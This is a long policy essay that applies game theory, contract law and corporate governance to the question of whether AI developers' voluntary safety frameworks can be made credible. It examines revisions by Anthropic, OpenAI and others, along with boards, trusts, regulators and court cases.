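A customer is like this lender. While two developers' models are about equally good, he can easily leave either one, and a developer should take that possibility seriously. Once one model is clearly better, or he has built his business around it, leaving becomes hard and he will probably stay. Customers are therefore least likely to punish a developer that is well ahead, although a pause by a leading developer would probably protect the public most.

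By the same reasoning, recruits are more credible punishers than staff. Amodei credits recruits with spreading Anthropic's responsible practices to its rivals, and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He has an interest in saying so, and he is describing rewards for good practice rather than punishment for dropping a pledge. But a recruit who joins one company because of its practices also turns another down, so a developer that drops a pledge could lose recruits even if nobody intends to punish it.

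A legislator who has argued for regulation gains from a revision because it supports her case, so she has no reason to forgive it. But a law would apply to every developer, not only the one that revised its pledge. Suppose a revision by one of five developers raises the chance of a law by 0.2, and the law would reduce each developer's payoff by 30. Each then loses 6 in expectation, including the four that changed nothing, so the developer responsible bears only a fifth of the total loss, or none if it wants the law.

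Rivals have the most credible punishment, since they would like to loosen their own safeguards anyway, but the public bears much of the risk. In the penance year, B is loose and A is strict, and people outside both companies are exposed to B's models. OpenAI's adjustment clause lets it loosen after a rival has, but no developer has agreed to the part of the penance that would restore order, which is to return to strict safeguards and accept a rival's looser ones for a while.

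A rival might instead advertise the broken promise. In another of Farrell and Maskin's examples, a firm can turn its competitor's high-profile advertising against it, and the attacker gains 2 while the competitor loses 2. A developer that advertises its caution is open to the same attack. But the attacker must not have weakened its own commitments, and by Zhu's count every developer that has issued a second version of its framework has weakened at least one.

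Researchers can punish a revision while losing almost nothing themselves, but a bad score matters to a developer only if customers, recruits or officials act on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered some of xAI's scores after the company revised its framework in August 2025. The February draft had committed xAI to having outside teams test its safeguards, while the August text said only that the company "may" give outside teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. The lower scores do not seem to have deterred xAI, which weakened or removed 24 more commitments in June 2026.

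### What followed OpenAI's revision of April 2025

Experts quoted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) were divided over OpenAI's revision. Several praised the company for publishing the new framework voluntarily and making its risk categories clearer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but added that he was happy overall to see the update.

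Others were harsher. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, took the clause about rivals to mean that nothing OpenAI said about safety was "carved in stone". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would downgrade risks just as their models came close to posing them. But a safety researcher at another organisation thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through rules on how people use the models, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. He asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him because his employer had not authorised him to speak. Many of the people best able to judge a framework work for companies with such restrictions, which limit criticism as well as praise.

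OpenAI did not need anything from these critics. The April 2025 text still appears to be in force, and the company did not promise to rewrite it until after the attack on Hugging Face.

### What followed Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment drew wider coverage, most of it unfavourable. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* called it the apparent start of "a scary slippery slope". The news site Semafor quoted a board member who preferred the new policy's flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, whose ropes were useful because he could not untie them when he wanted to.

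City AM also linked the revision to the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic earlier in the year. It cited unnamed reports that the company's policy changes were part of his reason for leaving. He left before the new version appeared, so his departure might reflect an internal argument about it, but one second-hand account is weak evidence that the revision led staff to leave.

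In online discussions among people who work on AI safety, critics objected that Anthropic had let others believe its commitments were firm, and some said they would treat any new commitments as statements of intent. Many also thanked the company for announcing the change before a model forced a decision. This leniency has a purpose, because if critics treat an open revision as harshly as a hidden one, developers learn to hide their revisions. Zhu's figures suggest that they already leave a good deal out.

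One long-standing sceptic remarked that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. People who never trusted a pledge have no trust to withdraw, so the penalty for revising it depends on how many people believed it. GovAI was also less troubled than others, partly because it had already thought that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. It points to a footnote in the policy's second version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act. GovAI says Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the pause was binding and did not correct it.

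GovAI viewed the revision rather negatively at first but more favorably on a closer reading, because it accepted much of the company's reasoning and valued the new Risk Reports. Forgiving a revision on its merits is different from forgiving it because punishment would also hurt the punisher. But an outsider who is open to persuasion may also accept reasons that only sound good.

GovAI also observes that deploying a model in breach of the old pause commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a Risk Report admitting unacceptable risk will not provoke the same reaction. A developer can therefore avoid a larger outcry later by withdrawing a pledge while it has no dangerous model ready to deploy.

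The strongest official pressure on Anthropic that week was for fewer restrictions. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (The Indian Express) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei on the day of the revision to relax the company's limits on military use by the end of the week. City AM reports that Anthropic risked losing Pentagon contracts or being labelled a "supply chain risk". Those limits are separate from the RSP, but anyone who admired or blamed Anthropic for holding to them had a second reason to change their mind about the company at the same time.

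### Why revenue cannot settle the question

Anthropic reported run-rate revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion on 12 February 2026, twelve days before the revision, and over $30 billion on 6 April, six weeks after it. The figure more than doubled, so customers did not leave in large numbers.

The growth does not show that the revision cost the company no revenue, because nobody knows what revenue would have been without it. At that pace, losing 5% of revenue would have set the company back less than four days. Comparing two figures taken 53 days apart could not reveal a loss that small, and neither could a careful forecast, because new models and publicity from the Pentagon dispute could easily have changed revenue by more. Business customers may also take months to change suppliers. Some customers may have valued the pledge but stayed, unhappily, because rival developers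 offered nothing firmer.

Some of the loss also does not show up in revenue, such as when a recruit goes elsewhere or an official stops relying on the company's word.

### Whether rivals followed

GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and hoped they would copy its Risk Reports. Zhu's counts allow a rough check. Before 24 February 2026, developers other than Anthropic had weakened, removed or moved 66 of the 88 existing commitments that they materially changed, or 75%. In the four revisions between April and July 2026, the figure was 52 of 89, or 58%. (Both figures leave out Microsoft's revision, which appeared in February.)

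Rivals did not weaken their frameworks more after Anthropic weakened its own. Google DeepMind and Meta both strengthened more commitments than they weakened in April, while xAI and Naver mostly weakened theirs. Four revisions are too few to explain the difference. The change closest to Anthropic's was Meta's, which dropped "Do not release" from its "high" risk threshold less than three months after Anthropic gave up its pause. Meta may have drafted the change before then. The sequence fits GovAI's fear, but nothing in Meta's text links its change to Anthropic's.

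There is better evidence that rivals did not punish Anthropic. Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. A chief executive who holds that view is unlikely to condemn a rival for acting on it.

The effect of OpenAI's revision on other developers is no easier to trace. xAI and Google DeepMind both loosened their frameworks within six months of it, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that neither clearly justified the changes. But xAI had been working from a draft it always meant to replace, and Google DeepMind had made its commitments depend on other developers two months before OpenAI did.

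Critics have influenced Anthropic on at least one other matter. In October 2026, safety advocates objected to a leaked AI safety bill that the company had drafted, because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the bill. Advocates may have more influence over a bill than over a company's own policy, which the company can change without their support. A bill needs other people's votes, so a company that hopes to pass one has to care whether advocates support it.

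### Disbelief as a slower punishment

Revising a pledge can still hurt a developer, because people may believe its next pledge less. They would be responding to what they learned about the developer, not carrying out a threat, and the two sides cannot agree to forget what was learned, even if both want the old trust back. Loss of trust therefore passes the test that permanent looseness fails.

Suppose outsiders think there is a 60% chance that a developer is reliable. A reliable developer revises a pledge three times in ten, for good reasons, and an unreliable one nine times in ten. After one revision, outsiders should lower the chance that the developer is reliable to one in three, and the chance that it will keep its next pledge from 46% to 30%. If a pledge that everyone was sure the developer would keep would bring goodwill worth 40, the next one brings 12 instead of 18.4.

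The developer loses 6.4 on every later pledge. If it makes one pledge a year starting next year, has a discount factor of 0.8 and never regains any trust, the loss adds up to 25.6. This is more than twice the revision cost of 12 in the earlier example, but less than the 30 that the developer gained by ending its pause. A developer in a hurry gives next year much less weight, so it loses less.

Trust can also recover, at a speed that depends on what the developer does next. GovAI thinks Anthropic can rebuild it by following through on the new policy. The company has met one of its published goals early, an automated method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons. It had set a target of 1 January 2027, with only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had compared the method with the bounty programmes it ran between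 April and September, which paid outsiders to find such weaknesses, and counted the goal as complete.

This is a real achievement, but it is weak evidence of reliability, because Anthropic had no reason to abandon the goal and judged the result itself. If a reliable developer meets such a goal 95% of the time and an unreliable one 90%, meeting it raises the chance that the developer is reliable only from 33% to 35%. If the reliable developer keeps an expensive pledge 70% of the time and the unreliable one 10%, keeping it would raise that chance from 33% to 78%. Outsiders will learn much more from whether Anthropic keeps the first pledge in version 3.0 that it would clearly profit from dropping.

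## Who could refuse a change

Staff, customers and critics can respond to a revision only after the developer has made it. To make its pledge believable from the start, a developer could instead give an outside party the right to refuse changes, for example by contract. Outsiders' trust in such a contract should depend on what the other party will want when the pledge becomes expensive to keep.

### A contract meant to influence an outsider

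Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, asked whether a firm can keep a rival out of its market by signing a contract with its own workers. The firm promises them it will keep production high whatever happens. High production keeps prices low, so a rival that believed the promise would stay away.

Suppose the rival would lose 6 if the firm kept production high and earn 4 if the firm cut it. Once the rival has entered, cutting production would save the firm 5 and cost the workers 1 in pay. The contract can no longer keep the rival out, so the firm pays the workers 3 to release it from the promise, and the firm and the workers each gain 2. A rival that expects this will enter. Dewatripont found that the contract does not deter entry when the firm and its workers have the same information.

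The result can change if the firm knows something that the workers do not. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) describes the order of events in Dewatripont's model. The firm and a union sign a contract. The rival sees the contract and decides whether to enter. The firm then privately learns something that affects its profit, and the union offers it a new contract.

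For example, suppose the firm would save either 2 or 10 by cutting production, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The union names a price for releasing the firm. If it asks for 2, the firm always accepts, and the workers gain 2 − 1 = 1. If it asks for 10, the firm accepts only half the time, but the workers then gain 9, so they gain 4.5 on average. The union therefore asks for 10, and a firm that would save only 2 keeps production high, even though both sides would be better off if it paid 1.5 to cut back. If the rival enters, it now has an equal chance of losing 6 or earning 4, so it stays out.

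The union can't offer a cheaper release only to the firm that would save 2, because the firm that would save 10 would ask for it too. The contract survives because the union can't trust the firm's stated reason for wanting to change it. This protection is fragile, since a union with time for a second offer would lower its price after a refusal, like the seller of the two-year machine.

Dewatripont points out that private information usually hurts people who sign a contract to share risk, but here it helps the signers, because they signed to influence somebody else.

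Suppose a developer backs a safety pledge with a contract to pay a university 40 if it ends a pause early. Ending the pause would gain it 30, so it seems to have no reason to do so. But the university gets nothing if the pause continues, so it would accept 15 to cancel the contract. The developer then ends the pause and keeps the other 15. Outsiders who can foresee this should ignore the contract.

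### A partner who cannot see what happened

Gerratana and Koçkesen show that a contract can also hold when nobody has private information about profits, as long as the partner cannot see what the outsider did. In their example, one person offers another a low share of some money, worth 1, or a high share, worth 3. She gets nothing if she refuses, so she would accept either offer, and she therefore gets the low one.

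Now suppose that before the offer she signs a contract with a friend who could earn 1 elsewhere. She will pay him 1 if she accepts the offer and nothing if she refuses. After she pays him, the low offer leaves her with nothing, so she may as well refuse it, while the high offer leaves her with 2. A person who expects her to refuse the low offer makes the high one.

If the friend could see that an offer was low, he would know that she was about to refuse it and pay him nothing, so he would gladly let her accept and pay him 0.5. But he sees only whether she accepts, and after a high offer she would also like to pay him 0.5 instead of 1. Any change that would help her after a low offer would help her after a high one too, so he learns nothing from her request. He expects that the offer was high, and he refuses the change.

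This does not always work. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's second example, a man and a woman each do better if they choose the same thing, but they disagree about which. Suppose she gets 2 if both go to the opera, 1 if both go to the football and 0 if they go to different places, and he chooses first. She would like to commit to the opera, so she promises to pay a friend 1 if she goes to the opera and 3 if she goes to the football. If the man chooses football anyway, she can offer the friend 1.1 wherever she goes. The friend would get only 1 under the original contract, because she would go to the opera, so the friend accepts without needing to know what the man chose. Gerratana and Koçkesen find that no such contract can commit her in this game if she and the friend can rewrite it.

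In the first example, the partner would lose money by agreeing if her reason were false, while in the second he gains either way. Gerratana and Kockesen (2012), in *Strategic Effects of Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, the published version of the paper, find that contracts with third parties still influence outsiders in a large class of games. A follow-up paper, *Commitment without Reputation*, adds that if the outsider can see the contract, the person who signed it gets the best result that any renegotiation-proof plan allows. If he cannot see it, many results are possible, and she cannot count on the best one.

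Gerratana and Koçkesen also cite Bensaid and Gary-Bobo, who found that some contracts hold because the two parties cannot pay each other. It is harder to persuade a partner to accept a change without being able to offer money.

These results suggest that giving someone a veto over changes to a safety pledge helps only if that person would not want the change, or if the developer could not easily get that person to agree. The university meets neither condition. A group of people who would be exposed to a dangerous model would meet the first, and an official who is barred from taking payment and cannot verify the developer's reasons might meet the second.

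### Creditors who must each agree

Another way to make agreement difficult is to require it from many people. Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein studied this for company debt in *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors* (1996). A manager who owes money to one bank can stop paying, even if he has the cash, and bargain for a smaller debt. If he owes it to many creditors, bargaining is slower and more likely to fail, so he has less reason to try. But the difficulty of bargaining also hurts a company that cannot pay. In their model, the best debt structure balances the two effects.

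Section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 makes some American debts especially hard to rewrite, because a bondholder's right to receive principal and interest on time cannot be taken away without that bondholder's consent. If each holder would agree to a reduction with probability 0.95, independently of the others, twenty holders would all agree 36% of the time, and a hundred holders less than 1% of the time. In practice they are even less likely to agree, because each hopes the others will accept less so that the company can pay him in full.

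A company can sometimes avoid the rule without changing the text of the bond. In *Marblegate v. Education Management* (2017), a company proposed to move its assets to a new subsidiary, which would have left the bondholders who refused its terms with a claim on a company with no assets. A federal appeals court allowed this because the bondholders still had their legal right to payment. An AI developer might likewise keep a pledge to pause but redefine the threshold that would trigger the pause, so a veto over changes to the pledge would have to cover the definitions as well.

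A developer could use bonds to make its pledge more expensive to drop. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds that would pay 0.25 percentage points more interest if it missed a climate target, and it had to pay the extra interest after missing its 2023 target. If a developer had $10 billion of bonds that would pay 2 percentage points more after it dropped a pledge, dropping it would cost $200 million a year. The bondholders would have no reason to waive the extra interest, and there would be too many of them to bribe. But the bonds would not create a veto, because bondholders would be paid more if the developer dropped the pledge and so would have no reason to stop it. A developer that could repay the bonds early could also avoid the extra interest.

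### Who can refuse a revision now

To refuse a change, someone must have the power to do so, want to use it, and learn of the change in time. The table shows whether each of the people and bodies most often suggested as a check on developers meets these three conditions.

| Candidate | May it refuse a change to a safety framework? | Does it have a reason to? | Would it know in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
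| The developer's own board | Yes | Sometimes, but it also answers for the business | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, Anthropic only has to consult it | Possibly, as the trustees have no financial stake | Yes |
| Embedded outside evaluators | No | Possibly, though they need the developer's cooperation | Probably |
| California's attorney general | No | Possibly | No, the developer has 30 days to explain |
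| The EU's AI Office | No, but it can act against a model | Possibly | Within days of the change |
| The US government, under the White House accord | No | Unlikely | Unclear |
| Customers and investors, in court | Rarely | Seldom | Usually only afterwards |

### Boards and Anthropic's trustees

A board of directors can refuse a revision, and it knows about it beforehand. But the board is also responsible for the company's survival, so it faces the same pressure as the executives. Anthropic's board approved version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

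Outsiders have more influence over Anthropic's board than is usual. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust holds a special class of shares that let it elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as independent people insulated from any financial interest in the company. By the autumn of 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, confirms that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

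On 7 October, loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, which left the trust's directors without a majority. The six sitting directors were three elected by the trust, one elected by investors, the chief executive Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei. By loops's account, the chief executive breaks ties. He is also one of the two people who propose changes to the RSP, so while the seat was empty he could have passed his own revision over the objections of all three of the trust's directors. With the fourth seat filled, the trust's directors could have stopped him by four votes to three.

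This assumes that the trust's directors would vote together, but they have to reach their own view of what is best for the company rather than act as the trustees' delegates. The trustees don't vote on the policy. If they strongly opposed a revision, their remedy would be to replace directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, so it would have to act through the board.

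Replacing directors is a drastic response to a change of wording. Trustees might think a revision slightly harmful but still prefer it to a public fight at a company that investors were expected to value at $1.5 trillion. If the company expects them to let it pass, their power will not deter a modest weakening. The threat of replacing directors is more believable against a change that the trustees would regard as abandoning the company's mission.

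The trustees are probably the best-placed candidates in terms of motive, because they gain nothing when the share price rises and the developer cannot easily win them over with a share of the profits. But they may sincerely accept the company's argument that pausing alone does more harm than good, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish their advice. The trust agreement is also private, according to loops. When it set up the trust, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, adds that the company has planned for the possibility that the trust's shares cease to exist. Its directors would then still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose.

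Since version 3.2 of the RSP, the trustees can request an external review of any Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. But Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide before they send the report to the trustees. External reviewers receive it within a week after that and have 30 days to comment. The trustees can block a decision only when it depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same danger anyway.

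These powers concern decisions made under the policy, and Anthropic granted them in the policy itself. Its board could remove them in the next version after consulting the trustees who would lose them. The trust's power to elect directors is much harder to take away because it comes from the company's charter. A developer can therefore revise a veto it grants in its own safety framework, just as it can revise its other pledges there.

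OpenAI has made some safety commitments to real counterparties, which is unusual. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI accepted conditions on how its nonprofit foundation would oversee safety. Under one condition, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI could weaken its Preparedness Framework without affecting that power. The committee may still agree with management, but OpenAI made this commitment to officials who can take the company to court, and it cannot quietly change the terms.

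### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match him, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators with employee-like access might learn of a planned revision before it took effect, but they have no power to refuse it.

Evaluators could still make weakening a pledge less attractive by making it harder to hide. With the earlier figures, a developer that would gain 30 by weakening a pledge and lose trust worth 40 if people noticed keeps the pledge once the chance that they notice is above three in four. An evaluator inside the company could raise the chance that far, but only if it may speak publicly about what it sees and people care when it does. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to stay also has a reason to save its complaints for serious matters.

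Amodei has since asked for something stronger. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed a law that would let regulators block a model's release, training or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. The law would also require embedded evaluators. The wording of a developer's own framework would then matter much less, because the regulator could block a dangerous model even if the framework allowed it.

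An earlier proposal makes this harder to assess. Nathan Calvin, the AI policy advocate, objected that a bill Anthropic had drafted, which leaked in the autumn, would have set "an enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a model. If the government could hardly ever use its veto, it would be little better off than with no veto. Calvin also thought that some of the bill's language would stop states from blocking dangerous models. Mowshowitz judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have replaced. Anthropic promised to revise it.

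### Laws that require an explanation

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would make developers accountable for their promises.

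The law gives nobody the power to reject the justification. A developer that wants to do something its framework forbids can change the framework, go ahead, and explain the change up to a month later. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, so a model could be out for weeks before the explanation is due. The penalty is also small, since Anthropic takes in $1 million in under 18 minutes at the $30 billion a year it reported in April.

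A duty to explain can still be useful because it gives critics something to examine, but Zhu found little sign of improvement. In the three revisions published with an account before SB 53 took effect, 60% of the material changes were silent on the strict reading, compared with 67% in the five that followed. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect, but a developer can meet the duty with a general explanation that leaves out individual changes. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

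New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a limit they could not have changed by editing their own documents. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a law closer to California's, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents.

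The European Union goes further than California. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to review their framework at least once a year, to record how and why each version changed, and to send the AI Office every update within five business days. Updates do not need the AI Office's approval. But under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion.

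The AI Office can therefore respond to a weak framework by acting against the model it covers, but this threat has limits. A developer can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that it complies with the act. The Commission cannot stop a company from training a model in California, though it can keep the model off the European market. European officials also want their economy to have the best models, so they may hesitate to exclude a leading developer over a clause in its framework.

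METR (2025) wrote a model framework to show developers how they could satisfy both the EU code and SB 53. Its chapter on updates covers what should prompt a review, what the review should contain, and the change log. A developer could follow all of it without asking anyone outside the company for permission.

The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and an official who shares that view is unlikely to object when a developer loosens its rules.

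### A second document for the regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply with the new laws. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI published a document covering both California and Europe in May 2026.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* designates itself, not the Preparedness Framework, as the company's framework under California's SB 53. On that reading, OpenAI could rewrite the Preparedness Framework without justifying the change under SB 53, and could break it without penalty. A court or the attorney general might disagree, since the two documents overlap and OpenAI describes them together as its safety practices.

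The governance framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage rather than thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. In some cases it also covers models used only inside the company. But it requires less of OpenAI when the remaining risk is too high. OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added safeguards, but the governance framework has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development at the Critical level.

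Calvin made a similar complaint about Anthropic's compliance framework, writing that it contained no binding rules on models used inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both the framework and the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility.

There is a reasonable case for having both a modest document that the state can enforce and an ambitious one that it cannot. A company that faces fines for breaking a promise will promise only what it is sure it can do. If California could penalise Anthropic for missing any goal in the RSP, Anthropic would probably remove the ambitious ones. The two documents together may therefore lead to more safety work than a single modest one.

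The drawback is that the law protects the promises developers were least likely to break. A promise to halt development stays in the document that the developer can change without explaining the change to a regulator. Splitting commitments between two documents also makes changes harder to follow. Zhu found that Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from the RSP to the compliance framework without telling readers of the RSP where they had gone. The compliance framework has a change log covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check the log against them.

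The law has also partly restored a risk category that OpenAI had removed. In April 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework. The governance framework covers "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference, because the European code requires it. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no capability tiers for it. Still, OpenAI cannot drop the category from this document by deciding that it no longer fits the company's criteria.

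OpenAI's procedure for changing the governance framework also differs slightly from the one for the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates. Material updates go to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days. The text does not require either body to approve the update.

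### Whether a court could hold a developer to its pledge

American courts generally enforce a promise when the other party gave something for it, which lawyers call consideration. A safety framework makes a promise to the general public, which gives nothing specific in return. Courts have treated similar company statements as policy rather than contract. In 2004 passengers sued Northwest Airlines for sharing their data despite the privacy statement on its website. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed their claims. He regarded the statement as a general description of policy and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read it.

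A court can also enforce a promise that somebody reasonably relied on, if that is the only way to avoid injustice. The classic American case is *Ricketts v. Scothorn* (1898). A grandfather gave his granddaughter a written promise of $2,000 so that she would not have to work, and she left her job. The court made his estate pay. An engineer who turned down a better offer because Anthropic had promised to pause could make a similar argument. He would have to show that the promise affected his decision, and that it was reasonable to rely on a document that Anthropic had reserved the right to change. Even if he won, a court would be more likely to award him money than to order the company to stop training a model.

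*Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) resembles the situation of Anthropic's employees. Pacific Bell had told its managers that it would find them other work if their jobs disappeared, and that it would keep this policy unless a change materially affected its business plan. It later withdrew the policy without showing that such a change had happened. The California Supreme Court held that the company could do so, because an employer may end such a policy after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, as long as it does not take away benefits that employees have already earned. A court that took the same view of safety frameworks would allow most revisions and might object only to sudden ones.

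Laws against deception apply more easily because they don't require a contract. When Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, changed its privacy policy in 2003 and applied the new policy to data it had already collected, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as unfair and deceptive, and the company settled in 2004. The FTC did not object to changing the policy for the future. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim that Nike had misled consumers about conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though it had made the statements in a public debate.

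These cases would help against a developer that claimed to follow its framework but did not, or that published a pledge it never intended to keep. They would help much less against one that changed its mind and announced the change. SB 53 has the same limit, since a developer that amends its framework before acting has not broken it.

Investors can sue too, now that Anthropic's shares are public, if the company misleads them about its safety practices. Most would probably welcome the end of an expensive pledge, so they have no reason to sue over a disclosed revision. Delaware law also lets shareholders who together own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation, or $2 million of its shares if that is less, sue over whether its directors balanced profit against the public benefit. An investor who cares about AI safety could afford that. But directors meet this duty if their decision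 is informed, disinterested and one that some sensible person would make. Given Anthropic's published reasons, its decision to adopt version 3.0 would very likely pass. The people who would suffer most from a dangerous model cannot bring this claim unless they own shares.

### When a veto protects a mistake

The main objection to giving anyone a veto is that developers wrote these rules before they understood what they were regulating. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for automated research. In version 3.4 (July 2026), it clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It wrote that the threshold was meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

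An outsider with a veto would have had to decide whether the change was a correction or a weakening. The change makes the threshold harder to reach, which looks like a weakening. But a steady trend is less alarming than an accelerating one, and the change did not stop Anthropic from declaring the threshold met four months later. A cautious official might have refused the change, which would have forced Anthropic to apply a definition it no longer thought measured the danger.

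How much harm this would do depends on how often a proposed loosening is an improvement. Suppose blocking a good change does society 3 units of harm and blocking a bad one prevents 20. An official who cannot tell them apart and refuses everything does more good than harm if more than about 13% of the changes are bad. If only one in ten is bad, ten refusals prevent 20 units of harm and cause 27. The official would do better if they could learn which changes are good, but then the developer could also win approval with a persuasive but false account.

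A veto can be limited to part of a document. The Trust Indenture Act requires each bondholder's consent only for changes to the payment of principal and interest, and a majority of bondholders can usually amend the other terms. A developer could similarly keep the right to change its tests, schedules and reporting on its own, but give up that right for the few terms that set out when it must stop. It would need to put those terms, and the definitions that determine when they apply, in an agreement with somebody who wants them to last. The hard cases would be changes like the one in version 3.4, where the definition itself seemed wrong. The agreement could name an independent body to decide these cases within a fixed time, so that a mistaken rule would last for months and not indefinitely.
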